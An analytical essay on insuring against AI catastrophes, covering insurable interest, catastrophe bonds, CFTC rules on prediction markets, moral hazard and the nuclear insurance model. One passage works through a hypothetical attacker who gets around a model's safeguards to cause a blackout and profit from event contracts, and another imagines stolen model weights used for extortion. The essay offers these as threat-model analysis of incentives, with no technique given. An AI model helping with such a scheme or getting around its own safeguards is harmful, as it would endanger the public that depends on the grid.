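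Governments have more influence over an AI disaster than over a hurricane. They regulate developers, and some run cyber operations. Their agencies may also decide what caused an incident. If a government's policy paid when its own cybersecurity agency blamed an AI system for a blackout, the government would be ruling on its own claim. The Caribbean governments with hurricane cover rely on American data, and an AI policy would need an equally independent source.

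### Shareholders, lenders, rivals and employees

Suppose a fund owns $50 million of shares in an AI developer and would lose $20 million if a catastrophe cut their price by 40%. Under *Macaura*, the fund couldn't insure the developer's data centre in its own name, but it could probably insure the value of its shares, as Wilson insured his stake in the telegraph cable. The fund wouldn't need liability cover, because shareholders don't normally owe a company's debts. A sole shareholder could rely on *Kosmopoulos* to insure the company's property, but it is less clear that an owner of 1% could.

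A lender with security over the data centre has a legal right in it. An unsecured lender's position is closer to that of Macaura, who was also his company's main creditor, and it would do better to insure the debt itself. A controlling shareholder or major lender can do much more than a small shareholder to cause a disaster, for example by replacing the directors or refusing to finance safety work. GSO's deal with Hovnanian showed that a lender holding enough credit default swaps on its borrower may want it to default.

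A rival developer normally has no right in another developer's business and can't be sure it would lose from a disaster there. It might suffer from tighter regulation or falling technology shares, or it might win the other firm's customers. So it probably lacks an insurable interest under Lawrence's test as well as Eldon's. A rival would also be a dangerous policyholder, since its engineers are among the people best able to find a weakness in a competing model and publish it.

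In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that rival developers owe any damages the responsible developer can't pay. That potential debt should give rivals an insurable interest, just as the responsible developer has one in its own liability. Friedman expects firms to respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety techniques and perhaps forming mutual insurers, as many of the largest American law firms have done for professional liability.

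The effect depends on how much of their share of the damages the rivals insure. Suppose a disaster at one developer would bring a rival $3 billion in new business and a $6 billion share of the damages. The rival would have a net loss of $3 billion, so it has a reason to help prevent the disaster. If it lawfully insured the whole $6 billion, it would gain $3 billion from the disaster. The indemnity principle wouldn't prevent this, because the policy would pay no more than the rival owed.

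An employee of an AI developer could insure her income or personal liability. She would struggle to insure the company's systems, since the Canadian court in *Kosmopoulos* refused to treat a director and employee as a custodian of his company's goods. Under the indemnity principle, an employee who lost a year's pay of $200,000 couldn't collect $5 million. That limit matters because an engineer who can alter a model's safeguards has power over the loss far out of proportion to her salary.

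A stranger fails both tests, so a policy in a stranger's name would be a wager policy. Most people who are legally strangers have no power over an AI catastrophe, but some, such as skilled hackers, might.

### Investors who sell protection

An investor in an AI catastrophe bond doesn't need an insurable interest, because the investor provides the cover. Someone who puts $10 million into a bond paying 12% earns $1.2 million a year and loses up to $10 million if the disaster happens. The investor therefore wants the developer to be careful, and may refuse to buy the developer's next bond if it isn't.

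AI Frontiers also describes a hedged strategy, in which investors earn interest on the bonds while betting against technology stocks, because a disaster large enough to trigger the bonds would probably send AI shares down sharply. If the shares fell by 25%, an investor who had bet against $40 million of them would gain $10 million, enough to cancel a $10 million loss on the bond. A bet against $80 million of shares would gain $20 million, leaving the investor $10 million ahead.

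The bond itself still pays nothing for a disaster. The profit comes from the bet against the shares, which anyone can make without owning a bond or having any stake in the developer. In this example, the bond's interest helps cover the cost of keeping the bet open. Reti and Weil present hedging as a way to attract buyers, and a modest hedge would do that without creating a motive for harm. But a developer couldn't assume that its bondholders wanted it to avoid a disaster unless it knew what other positions they held.

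### Event contracts

The main remaining route for a stranger who wants to be paid specifically when a disaster happens is a prediction market. These exchanges sell event contracts, which typically pay $1 if a stated event occurs and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 6 cents implies roughly a 6% chance. The buyer needs no insurable interest. The federal definition of a swap includes a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", without requiring that the consequence fall on the buyer.

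Some buyers do have a stake in the outcome. *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge* (Gouker, 2026) reproduces an advertisement from Kalshi, one of the largest exchanges, about a property manager in the ski town of Big Sky who bought contracts that would pay if the resort opened late, to offset lost bookings. He would probably meet Lawrence's test, but a gambler with no bookings could buy the same contract. *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer 'Insurance' Business With Kalshi Cover* (Gouker, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Kalshi also introduced an insurance-like product for consumers, so far limited to weather and concerts.

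The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates derivatives, prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC can add similar activities by rule. Its 2011 regulation went further and provided that exchanges "shall not list for trading" any contract involving these activities, as Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains.

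The CFTC proposed a replacement in June 2026 and has now approved a final version. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, published on 4 December, the new rule gives the agency 90 days to review a contract, requires it to begin within 10 days of the listing, and bans nothing automatically. The CFTC expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. If it issues no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay on the market. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

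The CFTC's proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), uses reasoning similar to the case for requiring an insurable interest. The agency worried that people might commit violence to collect a payout, or that traders might keep quiet about a plot they should report. But it declined to bring back the "economic purpose" test, repealed by Congress in 2000, which considered whether a contract was useful for hedging or setting prices. Hedging value now counts in a contract's favor but isn't required. The CFTC also noted that a ban might push trading to foreign exchanges with less supervision.

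How the rule would apply to an AI disaster depends on the contract's wording. The June proposal classified cyberterrorism as terrorism, and one of its examples was a contract on a politically motivated cyberattack that shuts down electricity transmission in New York for more than 24 hours. The classification would be the same if the attackers used an AI model. A contract on whether criminals will use a model to rob a particular bank would involve unlawful activity, and the CFTC considered such contracts highly likely to fail.

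A contract that paid whenever AI-related losses passed $5 billion would also come under review, because a terrorist attack could cause such losses. The proposal treats a broadly worded contract as involving terrorism, war or assassination unless its terms exclude them.

If the final rule keeps this approach, the exchange could limit the contract to accidents. A contract on an accidental blackout caused by an AI system might then fall outside the special review, unless the system broke a law in the process. It is unclear whether a model acting on its own can break a law. The exchange would still have a general duty not to list contracts that are easy to manipulate. But accidental losses are the ones an employee or a careless developer can influence most.

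Contracts on the wider effects of an AI catastrophe would be even easier to list. The CFTC gave the example of a contract on crude oil prices, which doesn't involve war even though war affects those prices. By the same reasoning, a contract on AI share prices wouldn't involve terrorism, although it might pay out after an AI-assisted attack.

The AI contracts that have attracted attention so far are of this financial kind. On the exchange Polymarket, traders can bet on Anthropic's value when it first sells shares to the public (Polymarket, *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*). In October 2026 they put the chance of the "AI bubble" bursting by the end of the year at 6% (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026).

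No contract that pays directly on an AI disaster seems to have attracted similar notice, but one may exist. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* reports about 1,600 new listings in 2025 and that event contracts already cover natural disasters and geopolitics. An exchange can certify a contract itself and list it without the CFTC's prior approval. The agency can ask the exchange to suspend trading during a review but can't require it to.

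Several states regard event contracts as gambling, while the CFTC claims exclusive authority over those on registered exchanges. In October, courts were split on whether that authority is exclusive, according to The Defiant's *US Event-Contract Rules* (2026). A win for the states could restrict who may sell these contracts, but gambling laws wouldn't require buyers to show an insurable interest.

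### A buyer who can cause the disaster

A hypothetical contract costs 2 cents and pays $1 if an AI model causes a blackout of more than 24 hours in a certain city this year. A buyer has found a way around one model's safeguards and thinks she could use the model to shut down the city's power. She spends $20,000 on a million contracts, which would pay $1 million.

The attack would cost her $50,000 to prepare. She also puts her chance of prison at 10% and regards prison as equivalent to losing $5 million, so the risk of punishment is equivalent to losing another $500,000. Without the contracts, she would lose the equivalent of $550,000 by attacking, so she has no financial reason to do it. With them, a successful attack leaves her $430,000 ahead after paying for the contracts.

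The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, the expected payout falls to $500,000 and she loses $70,000 on average. A large purchase would also push up the price. At an average of 50 cents per contract, she would lose $50,000 even if the attack were certain to succeed, so a thin market offers some protection. Total trading in Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation, for example, had reached only about $319,000. A limit on each buyer's holdings would help more, since a maximum payout of $25,000 wouldn't cover the cost of preparing the attack.

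An insurer, unlike an exchange, would have to consider whether this buyer had any stake in the city's power supply. The CFTC does, however, favor measures such as checking customers' identities and barring people likely to have inside information. In April 2026 the CFTC charged a US service member with using confidential information about a military operation to trade contracts related to Nicolás Maduro on an unregistered platform.

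Barring insiders works best when an exchange can list them, as it can with a football team's players or a developer's staff. But it has no list of the people who have found a way to misuse a model, and any of them could be a dangerous holder of this contract.

Defenders of such markets could argue that the price would warn the public and help insurers set premiums. The warning would be least reliable when somebody was planning an attack. As the CFTC pointed out, the planners could bet that their own attack would not happen, to make it seem less likely. The employees who know most about a model's weaknesses may also have a legal duty not to trade.

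### The holders compared

Every result below applies older law to a new kind of loss. The label "Inference" marks results for which the law is unsettled or no court has ruled on a comparable holder.

| Holder | Interest | Power over the loss | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with liability cover | Damages it may owe | Very high | Valid |
| Developer with parametric cover | Damages, plus other losses from the event | Very high, including over the records | Valid if it suffers a real loss (inference) |
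| Business customer | Its own property and income, and what it may owe | High over its own systems | Valid for its own losses |
| Potential victim | Own property; income that depends on others' property | Very low | Valid for property; likely valid for income in New York (inference) |
| Government with parametric cover | Public property, emergency costs and tax revenue | Moderate, and high if its agency decides the cause | Valid if the payout reflects a likely loss (inference) |
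| Shareholder | Value of its shares | Low unless it has control | Valid on the shares, doubtful on the company's property (inference) |
| Lender | Its loan and any security | Low to high, depending on the size of the loan | Valid on security, likely valid on the debt (inference) |
| Rival without shared losses | Uncertain, and it may gain | Moderate | Probably void (inference) |
| Rival with shared losses | Its share of the damages | Moderate | Valid up to that share (inference) |
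| Employee | Income and personal liability | High for some staff | Valid for those losses only (inference) |
| Stranger with an insurance policy | None | Usually none, but high for a skilled attacker | Void as a wager |
| Stranger with an event contract | None needed | Usually none, but high for a skilled attacker | Probably barred for terrorism or crime; possibly allowed for accidents (inference) |
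| Catastrophe bond investor | None needed, since the investor provides the cover | Low | Lawful, even with a bet against technology shares (inference) |

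## Does liability cover make a developer less careful?

Liability insurance once struck many lawyers as improper because it lets people pay an insurer to bear the cost of their own carelessness, and the Soviet Union banned it. American courts accepted it gradually, starting with ships. By the mid-nineteenth century, they agreed that a shipowner could collect on a marine policy even if the crew's negligence had caused the loss.

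*Phoenix Insurance Company v. Erie and Western Transportation Company* (1886) concerned negligence with other people's property. In July 1874 the steamer *Merchant* left Chicago with a cargo of grain and ran aground in dense fog the next morning because those in charge were negligent. Phoenix paid the grain's owners under their policies and then tried to recover the money from the carrier, but the shipping contract gave the carrier the benefit of any insurance on the cargo.

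The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the clause giving the carrier the benefit of the owners' insurance, with Justice Bradley dissenting. Justice Gray reasoned that the clause was valid because the carrier could have bought its own insurance on the grain against its employees' negligence. He saw no conflict with public policy, because a carrier that buys insurance still owes the owners just as much and "increases his means of meeting that responsibility". By contrast, the court treated as void any contract in which a carrier disclaimed liability for its own negligence, which takes away the owners' claim. The court affirmed the rule in 1890, in a case about cotton that railroads had left exposed to fire.

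Gray's argument answers the worry that insurance cheats victims, but not the worry that an insured captain will go faster in fog. Courts nevertheless fully accepted liability cover, and Trout cites estimates that liability insurers now pay 90% of the money received by victims of negligence and other civil wrongs.

The law doesn't let people insure against harm they cause on purpose. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer doesn't have to pay for a loss the policyholder causes wilfully, but it can't refuse to pay because the policyholder was negligent. So a terrorist who uses an AI model in an attack can't insure against the damages, but the model's developer can insure against a claim that its safeguards were inadequate.

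The hard case is a developer whose own tests reveal a serious danger and whose executives release the model anyway. A court might call that recklessness, which falls between negligence and intent. Trout notes that insurers sometimes refuse to pay when a policyholder breaks the policy's terms by acting recklessly. The threat of refusal would keep executives afraid of a disaster, but a refusal could also leave the victims without the insurer's money.

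### How cover changes the reward for care

Steven Shavell, in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979), analysed two partial remedies for moral hazard. An insurer can make the policyholder bear part of each loss, or it can observe how much care the policyholder takes and base the price on that. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) surveys theory in which moral hazard leads to contracts that cover less than the full loss.

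Shavell also studied judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. A developer with $20 billion that might do $200 billion of harm can lose only $20 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful even without insurance. Insurance could make it more or less careful, depending on the size of the policy and how well the insurer can judge the developer's care.

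The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly probability of a harm H by d. The developer has assets A and a policy with limit L. The insurer would pay I, which is the smaller of L and H. A share s of the change in risk shows up in the premium, so s is 1 if the insurer notices the whole improvement and 0 if it notices nothing. The developer's yearly gain from the precaution is:

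d × (s × I + the smaller of A and H − I)

The part with s is the saving on the premium. The rest comes from the harm above the policy limit, which the developer itself would have to pay for, up to everything it owns.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause $200 billion in harm (H), the developer has $20 billion in assets (A), and a precaution costing $500 million a year would cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by 0.005 × $200 billion, or $1 billion a year, which is twice its cost. An uninsured developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected losses would fall by just 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million a year, and it would not take the precaution.

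A $200 billion policy protects the developer's own assets, and its gain from the precaution is s × $1 billion, or nothing if the insurer doesn't notice the precaution. Cover gives the developer more reason to be careful than no cover does if s exceeds 10%, and the gain exceeds the precaution's cost if s exceeds 50%.

The comparison reverses for a smaller disaster. If the harm is $15 billion, the developer can pay for all of it, so the same cut in risk is worth $75 million a year both to society and to an uninsured developer. With full cover, the developer gains only s × $75 million, so any s below 1 weakens its incentive to take care. If the precaution costs $60 million, an uninsured developer would take it, but a fully covered one would do so only if s were above 80%.

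| Harm | Policy limit | Gain if s = 0 | Gain if s = 50% | Gain if s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | No cover | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $100 million | $105 million | $110 million |
| $200 billion | $20 billion | $100 million | $150 million | $200 million |
| $200 billion | $200 billion | $0 | $500 million | $1 billion |
| $15 billion | No cover | $75 million | $75 million | $75 million |
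| $15 billion | $2 billion | $65 million | $70 million | $75 million |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | $0 | $37.5 million | $75 million |

No insurer could sell the $200 billion policy. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover across all its policies. Even with that much cover and a perfectly informed insurer, the developer would gain only $200 million from the $500 million precaution. The $2 billion limit in Trout's proposed mandate would change the developer's gain by at most $10 million in either direction. At that limit, the premium alone would have little effect on how careful the developer is.

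The developer also wouldn't choose to buy very large cover. At a 1% annual risk, a fair premium for $200 billion of cover is $2 billion a year, while an uninsured developer would lose only $200 million a year on average. This is why proposals to make judgment-proof firms more careful through insurance usually make the cover compulsory.

The developer's incentive to take care also depends on whether it or the insurer pays first. According to Trout, Weil would prefer cover that starts only after a disaster has exhausted the developer's own assets. In the illustration, the retention would be $20 billion. The developer would keep its whole $75 million incentive in the smaller disaster. In the larger one, it would keep its original $100 million incentive and gain up to $900 million more from lower premiums if the policy covered the remaining $180 billion. But such a policy would protect none of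 the developer's own assets.

### What the illustration leaves out

The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a firm close to bankruptcy can have an extra reason to spend on care. If a disaster happens, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims, so precautions effectively cost its owners less than the amount spent. The discount equals the chance of disaster. If that chance is 40%, a $500 million precaution effectively costs the owners $300 million. At 0.5% it costs them $497.5 million, so the discount is almost worthless for rare catastrophes.

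Bankruptcy also costs owners their future profits. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric included this survival motive in a 2017 model that Trout discusses. Suppose the developer's owners expect future profits worth $100 billion today, and would lose them along with the $20 billion of assets. The $500 million precaution now saves the uninsured developer an expected $600 million (0.005 × $120 billion), so the developer takes it. A $200 billion policy would let the company survive the disaster, and would then weaken care unless s exceeded 60%, compared with 10% when only the assets were at stake. A $2 billion policy would barely reduce the fear of bankruptcy.

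A firm's desire to survive can also make it less careful. Evans and Gilpatric found that firms take less care when they are more likely to fail from low profits than from paying damages, because spending on care lowers profits further. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position because they spend far more than they earn and fear falling behind a competitor more than they fear a rare disaster.

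Evans and Gilpatric would rather make firms hold a minimum amount of assets than make them buy insurance. Trout answers that having to close when its assets fall below a threshold puts a firm under more financial pressure. He also argues that insurers can do things an asset requirement can't, such as demand particular safeguards or refuse cover.

The illustration assumes that courts make developers pay for all the harm they cause, up to what the developers can afford, and that the government won't bail them out. If either assumption fails, the uninsured developer has even less reason to be careful.

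The value of s is the most disputed assumption. The law professors Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage safety, because they can't tell how risky each company is. Trout agrees that such pricing will be hard, but points out that insurers can also make a safeguard a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

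The value of s can also differ between precautions. An insurer can easily check whether a developer has tested its model, but not whether the test was any good. According to *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an unsigned memo, insured developers may shift their effort to controls that are easy to show but reduce the danger less. A low average s might then hide the worse problem that cover rewards the wrong precautions.

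### Could insurers correct other causes of carelessness?

Trout's framework starts with how careful a company would be without insurance, given liability law, the market and its own interests. He calls anything that pushes care away from the socially best level a distortion. Insurance adds moral hazard, which reduces care, but the insurer's own efforts may increase it. If those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, insurance has a net regulatory effect. If a company already takes the socially best level of care, as the uninsured developer does in the $15 billion example, insurance can't improve on it.

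Trout concludes that being judgment-proof, the distortion economists have studied most, isn't the main problem for leading AI developers. He asked whether they could pay a sudden $20 billion liability. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups couldn't, and whether OpenAI could depended on whether its investors would put in more money or pull out. According to a report Trout cites, OpenAI's projections implied that it could lose as much as $14 billion in 2026.

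Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, not because a catastrophe would cost that much. A company with $400 billion could easily pay $20 billion, but it could pay only a fifth of the cost of a $2 trillion disaster. Trout compares extreme losses to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States roughly $16 trillion. His test therefore shows that insurers can do little about the largest developers being unable to pay for the worst disasters, but it doesn't show that those developers have enough to lose.

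His case for insurance rests mainly on four other distortions.

Developers expect the leading company to win an enormous market, so they race for the lead and favour research that makes models more capable over research on rare disasters. As evidence, Trout cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. An insurer has no stake in which developer wins, so it could insist on the same minimum safeguards for all of them. Even an insurer that couldn't judge safeguards could charge more for larger deployments, which Trout thinks would slow the race.

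For premiums to make a developer more careful, they would have to be high enough for it to notice. Suppose an insurer offered a $2 billion policy at 10% of the limit, the top of the range that Trout heard from insurers for much smaller policies. The developer would pay $200 million a year, at most 4% of the $5 billion or more that OpenAI is estimated to have spent on research and development in 2024. That might restrain a small developer, but it is unlikely to slow the largest. Trout also concedes that fair premiums alone wouldn't change the incentives that drive the race among developers, so most of the insurer's power would come from its ability to refuse cover. If insurance were mandatory, a refusal could shut a developer down. If the insurer were a mutual, the developer's competitors would be the ones refusing it, though Trout notes that antitrust law would still forbid them to exclude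 a rival arbitrarily.

Developers tend to underfund safety research because the one that pays for it bears the whole cost, while its competitors can use many of the results. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $40 million to each of five developers. None of them would fund it alone, even though it is worth $200 million in total. An insurer covering all five could fund it, because the research would save the insurer money on every policy.

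How much an insurer saves when research prevents disasters depends on its policy limits. If research cut the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points at each of the five developers, society would save an expected $1 billion a year. An insurer with a $2 billion policy for each developer would save an expected $10 million, or 1% of society's savings, so it would leave most worthwhile research unfunded. A mutual might do better, since its members also want to protect the industry's reputation. Trout accepts that insurers wouldn't fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on existing products, and that public grants would remain essential.

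A disaster at one developer could turn the public and regulators against all of them, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant turned them against American nuclear power. Each developer is tempted to save money on safety because its competitors would share the damage. Trout thinks a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers, could make them police one another. An ordinary liability insurer would have less reason to try, since it pays for damages but not for other developers' lost sales. Trout concedes that American nuclear operators already had liability cover from an ordinary insurer at the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

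Technology founders tend to be more optimistic and tolerant of risk than other people, and venture capital rewards them for it. Trout adds that the company most willing to race ahead is likely the one that most underestimates the danger. The risk of a dangerous release also grows with the number of companies. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one released it. Insurers have more practice with rare disasters than developers do, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years.

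The research on founders that Trout cites covers entrepreneurs in general, but some AI leaders have publicly given high estimates of the danger. Trout also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. Someone who gives that estimate recognises the risk, though they may still overrate their own company's ability to avoid it. An insurer's calculations would be more useful to a founder who had underestimated the danger than to one who understood it but felt unable to stop while competitors continued.

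### Claimants, courts and underwriters

Christopher Parsons, in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* (2003), called the effect of insurance on the policyholder's behaviour, here the developer's, policyholder hazard. He also named claimant, jurisprudential and underwriting hazards, which arise because liability cover affects the people who sue, the courts that decide their cases and the insurers themselves.

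Claimants may sue more readily when they know that an insurer can pay. The unsigned memo cites a study of shareholder lawsuits against company directors. The study found that courts dismissed a larger share of these suits after companies had to disclose what they paid for directors' liability cover, which suggests that disclosing the insurance attracted weaker suits.

More lawsuits could still make a developer safer if too few victims would otherwise recover their losses. In the earlier example of a $300,000 safeguard, courts made the developer pay in only one case in five, so the safeguard saved it $100,000 in premiums. If visible cover raised that share to four in five, the safeguard would save $400,000 and be worth buying. Weak suits don't have this benefit because they cost the developer money however careful it has been.

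Insurance can also tempt outsiders to cause a loss. Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2020), in *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds*, call this third-party moral hazard. One of their examples is kidnapping insurance, since a kidnapper can demand more for a hostage whose insurer will pay. A thief who stole a model's weights and threatened to publish them might demand more if the developer's insurer would have to pay for the resulting disaster. More careful releases would not deter the thief, but better security would.

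Jurisprudential hazard is the possibility that courts and legislators will expand liability because insurers can afford it. American federal rules forbid lawyers to use a defendant's insurance as proof of negligence. According to research cited in *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, jurors often discuss it anyway, but this has at most a weak or inconsistent effect on the size of awards. The memo suggests that courts might also relax the rules of proof when nobody can tell which model caused a harm. Similarly, in 1980 California let victims of the drug DES who couldn't identify the manufacturer recover damages from several manufacturers according to market share.

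A rule like that could make developers more careful about future models, but it can't change decisions they have already made. It would also make old policies cost insurers more than they expected, which gives insurers a reason to lobby against broader liability. Trout cites a study of the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced them.

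Underwriting hazard comes from the insurer's own decisions. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a reckless one may charge both the same price. Safer homeowners overcharged in this way could drop their cover, but a careful developer required to buy insurance would have to stay and subsidise the reckless one.

An underwriter may also have a personal reason to charge too little, because a cheap policy brings in business now and any claim may arrive after the underwriter has left. If the yearly risk of a claim is 1%, an underwriter who leaves after four years has about a 96% chance of never seeing one.

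An insurer can also reduce what it pays without reducing harm. Trout describes how, after some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because a written report might be evidence of negligence. This lowered the risk of paying damages but made it harder for the policyholder to learn from the attack. If an AI developer's insurer did the same, the developer might know less about why its model had failed than it would without insurance.

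The single insurer that Trout favours would face a related temptation. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry would therefore gain from making every developer meet the current standard, but could lose from research that raised the standard, because developers that hadn't caught up would be easier to sue. Trout's remedy is strict liability for AI catastrophes. Developers would then owe damages whatever the industry standard was, so safety research would no longer increase the insurer's costs in this way, and there would be less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness.

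## What happened to safety when other dangerous industries were insured?

In theory, insurance can make a firm more or less careful, depending largely on how much of the firm's care the insurer can see and reward. Other dangerous industries have had compulsory or near-universal insurance for decades, and economists have measured what happened to accidents in some of them. The AI proposals borrow most from American nuclear power.

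### How America insures its reactors

Power companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because they couldn't buy affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes a reactor's owner responsible for nuclear harm to the public, requires the owner to carry insurance, and caps total liability. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Ordinary American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents.

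The money comes in layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, give these figures for 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
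| Retrospective premiums, due after the accident | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | $15.0 billion ($158 million per reactor) |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Damage above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

The owners pay their retrospective premiums in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

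A company whose reactor melts down pays the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other owner. If it has one reactor, an accident that used up all $16.3 billion of coverage would cost it at most $165.9 million in damages, or about 1% of the total. Liability therefore gives an American reactor owner little reason to prevent the worst accidents. If the system has made plants safer, it has done so through inspections, the regulator's power over licences and the owner's wish to keep a very expensive plant.

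The Act's one serious test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and the insurers later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They had spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has yet needed money from the second layer of coverage.

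### Insurers who inspect

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only pool that sells nuclear liability cover in the United States. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and gives each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout, citing research by John Gudgel, reports that this factor tracks both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. This suggests that ANI can tell better-run plants from worse ones. Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023) describes the arrangement as a partnership between the government, private insurers and power companies.

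The surcharge can't matter much to a power company, because even doubling the average premium would cost little compared with what a reactor earns. In 2025 that premium was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, or 0.2% of the $500 million limit. ANI has influence mostly because an owner must have its cover to operate. For new reactors, insurers' engineers have a say before construction starts. The broker WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026) says their due diligence "quietly determines whether projects move forward", though a broker has an interest in saying so.

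Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government's estimate at the time was once in 20,000. A 1992 study of past accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. At that rate, however, roughly 100 American reactors running for 33 years would have had about eight such accidents, and Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012) counted no major incident since Three Mile Island. Either the plants became much safer after 1979 or the insurers had overestimated the risk.

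### The industry polices itself

Insurance from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Afterwards, a panel appointed by President Carter recommended a new industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, explained the motive to other executives: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

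INPO inspects plants, collects good practice and grades operators. It relies mainly on peer pressure, but it also has financial leverage through insurance. The NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up the plant after an accident. Only the operators' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), currently sells it. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to cover and at what price. An operator that left INPO would therefore struggle to keep its licence.

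*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recounts that when one utility ignored warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), INPO shared them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Taylor and Wolak credit INPO with much of the industry's later improvement. They cite American reactors' output, which rose from under 50% of the maximum in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. But this measures how often plants were running, and only indirectly how safe they were, and it had begun to rise before INPO existed. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO, or how much smaller it would have been without NEIL's premiums to back INPO.

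NEIL is also an imperfect model for an AI mutual, because the NRC-required insurance it provides pays to clean up the operator's own site. An AI mutual would pay for harm to outsiders, where moral hazard tends to be worse. ANI does insure harm to outsiders, but it is owned by insurance companies, not by the plant operators it insures.

Nuclear history also bears on Friedman's proposal to make AI developers pay one another's unpaid damages. In 1975, Congress added retrospective premiums that nuclear operators could owe for one another's negligence. But as Trout points out, the operators formed neither a mutual nor an effective body to police themselves until after the 1979 accident. This timing is evidence against the suggestion, in a short essay by Reddy, that INPO arose partly because of those premiums.

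Fear for their shared reputation motivated nuclear plant owners, but it can encourage secrecy as well as care. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say that the cap spares the industry the cost of its worst accidents. Damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the second layer applies separately to each reactor. Congress would have to decide what to do about damages above that limit.

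The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of an accident, which nobody knows. If one reactor could cause $90 billion of harm, the cap would leave out $73.7 billion of it. That is worth $737,000 a year to the industry if the yearly chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000, and $7.4 million if it is 1 in 10,000. In a doctoral thesis, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst modeled regulators, operators, insurers and consumers, partly to correct earlier estimates of the subsidy.

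Supporters reply that victims get a sure and fairly quick source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* says that the public has gained at minimal cost to the taxpayer. That is true so far, but it would also be true of a badly underpriced guarantee that nobody had yet claimed on. Trout accepts a cap on AI liability because premiums for uncapped liability would be prohibitive and because, in his view, firms stop taking extra care once the possible damages are large enough. His 2024 paper puts that point at around $200 billion, about twelve times the nuclear cap.

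### Oil wells and fuel tanks

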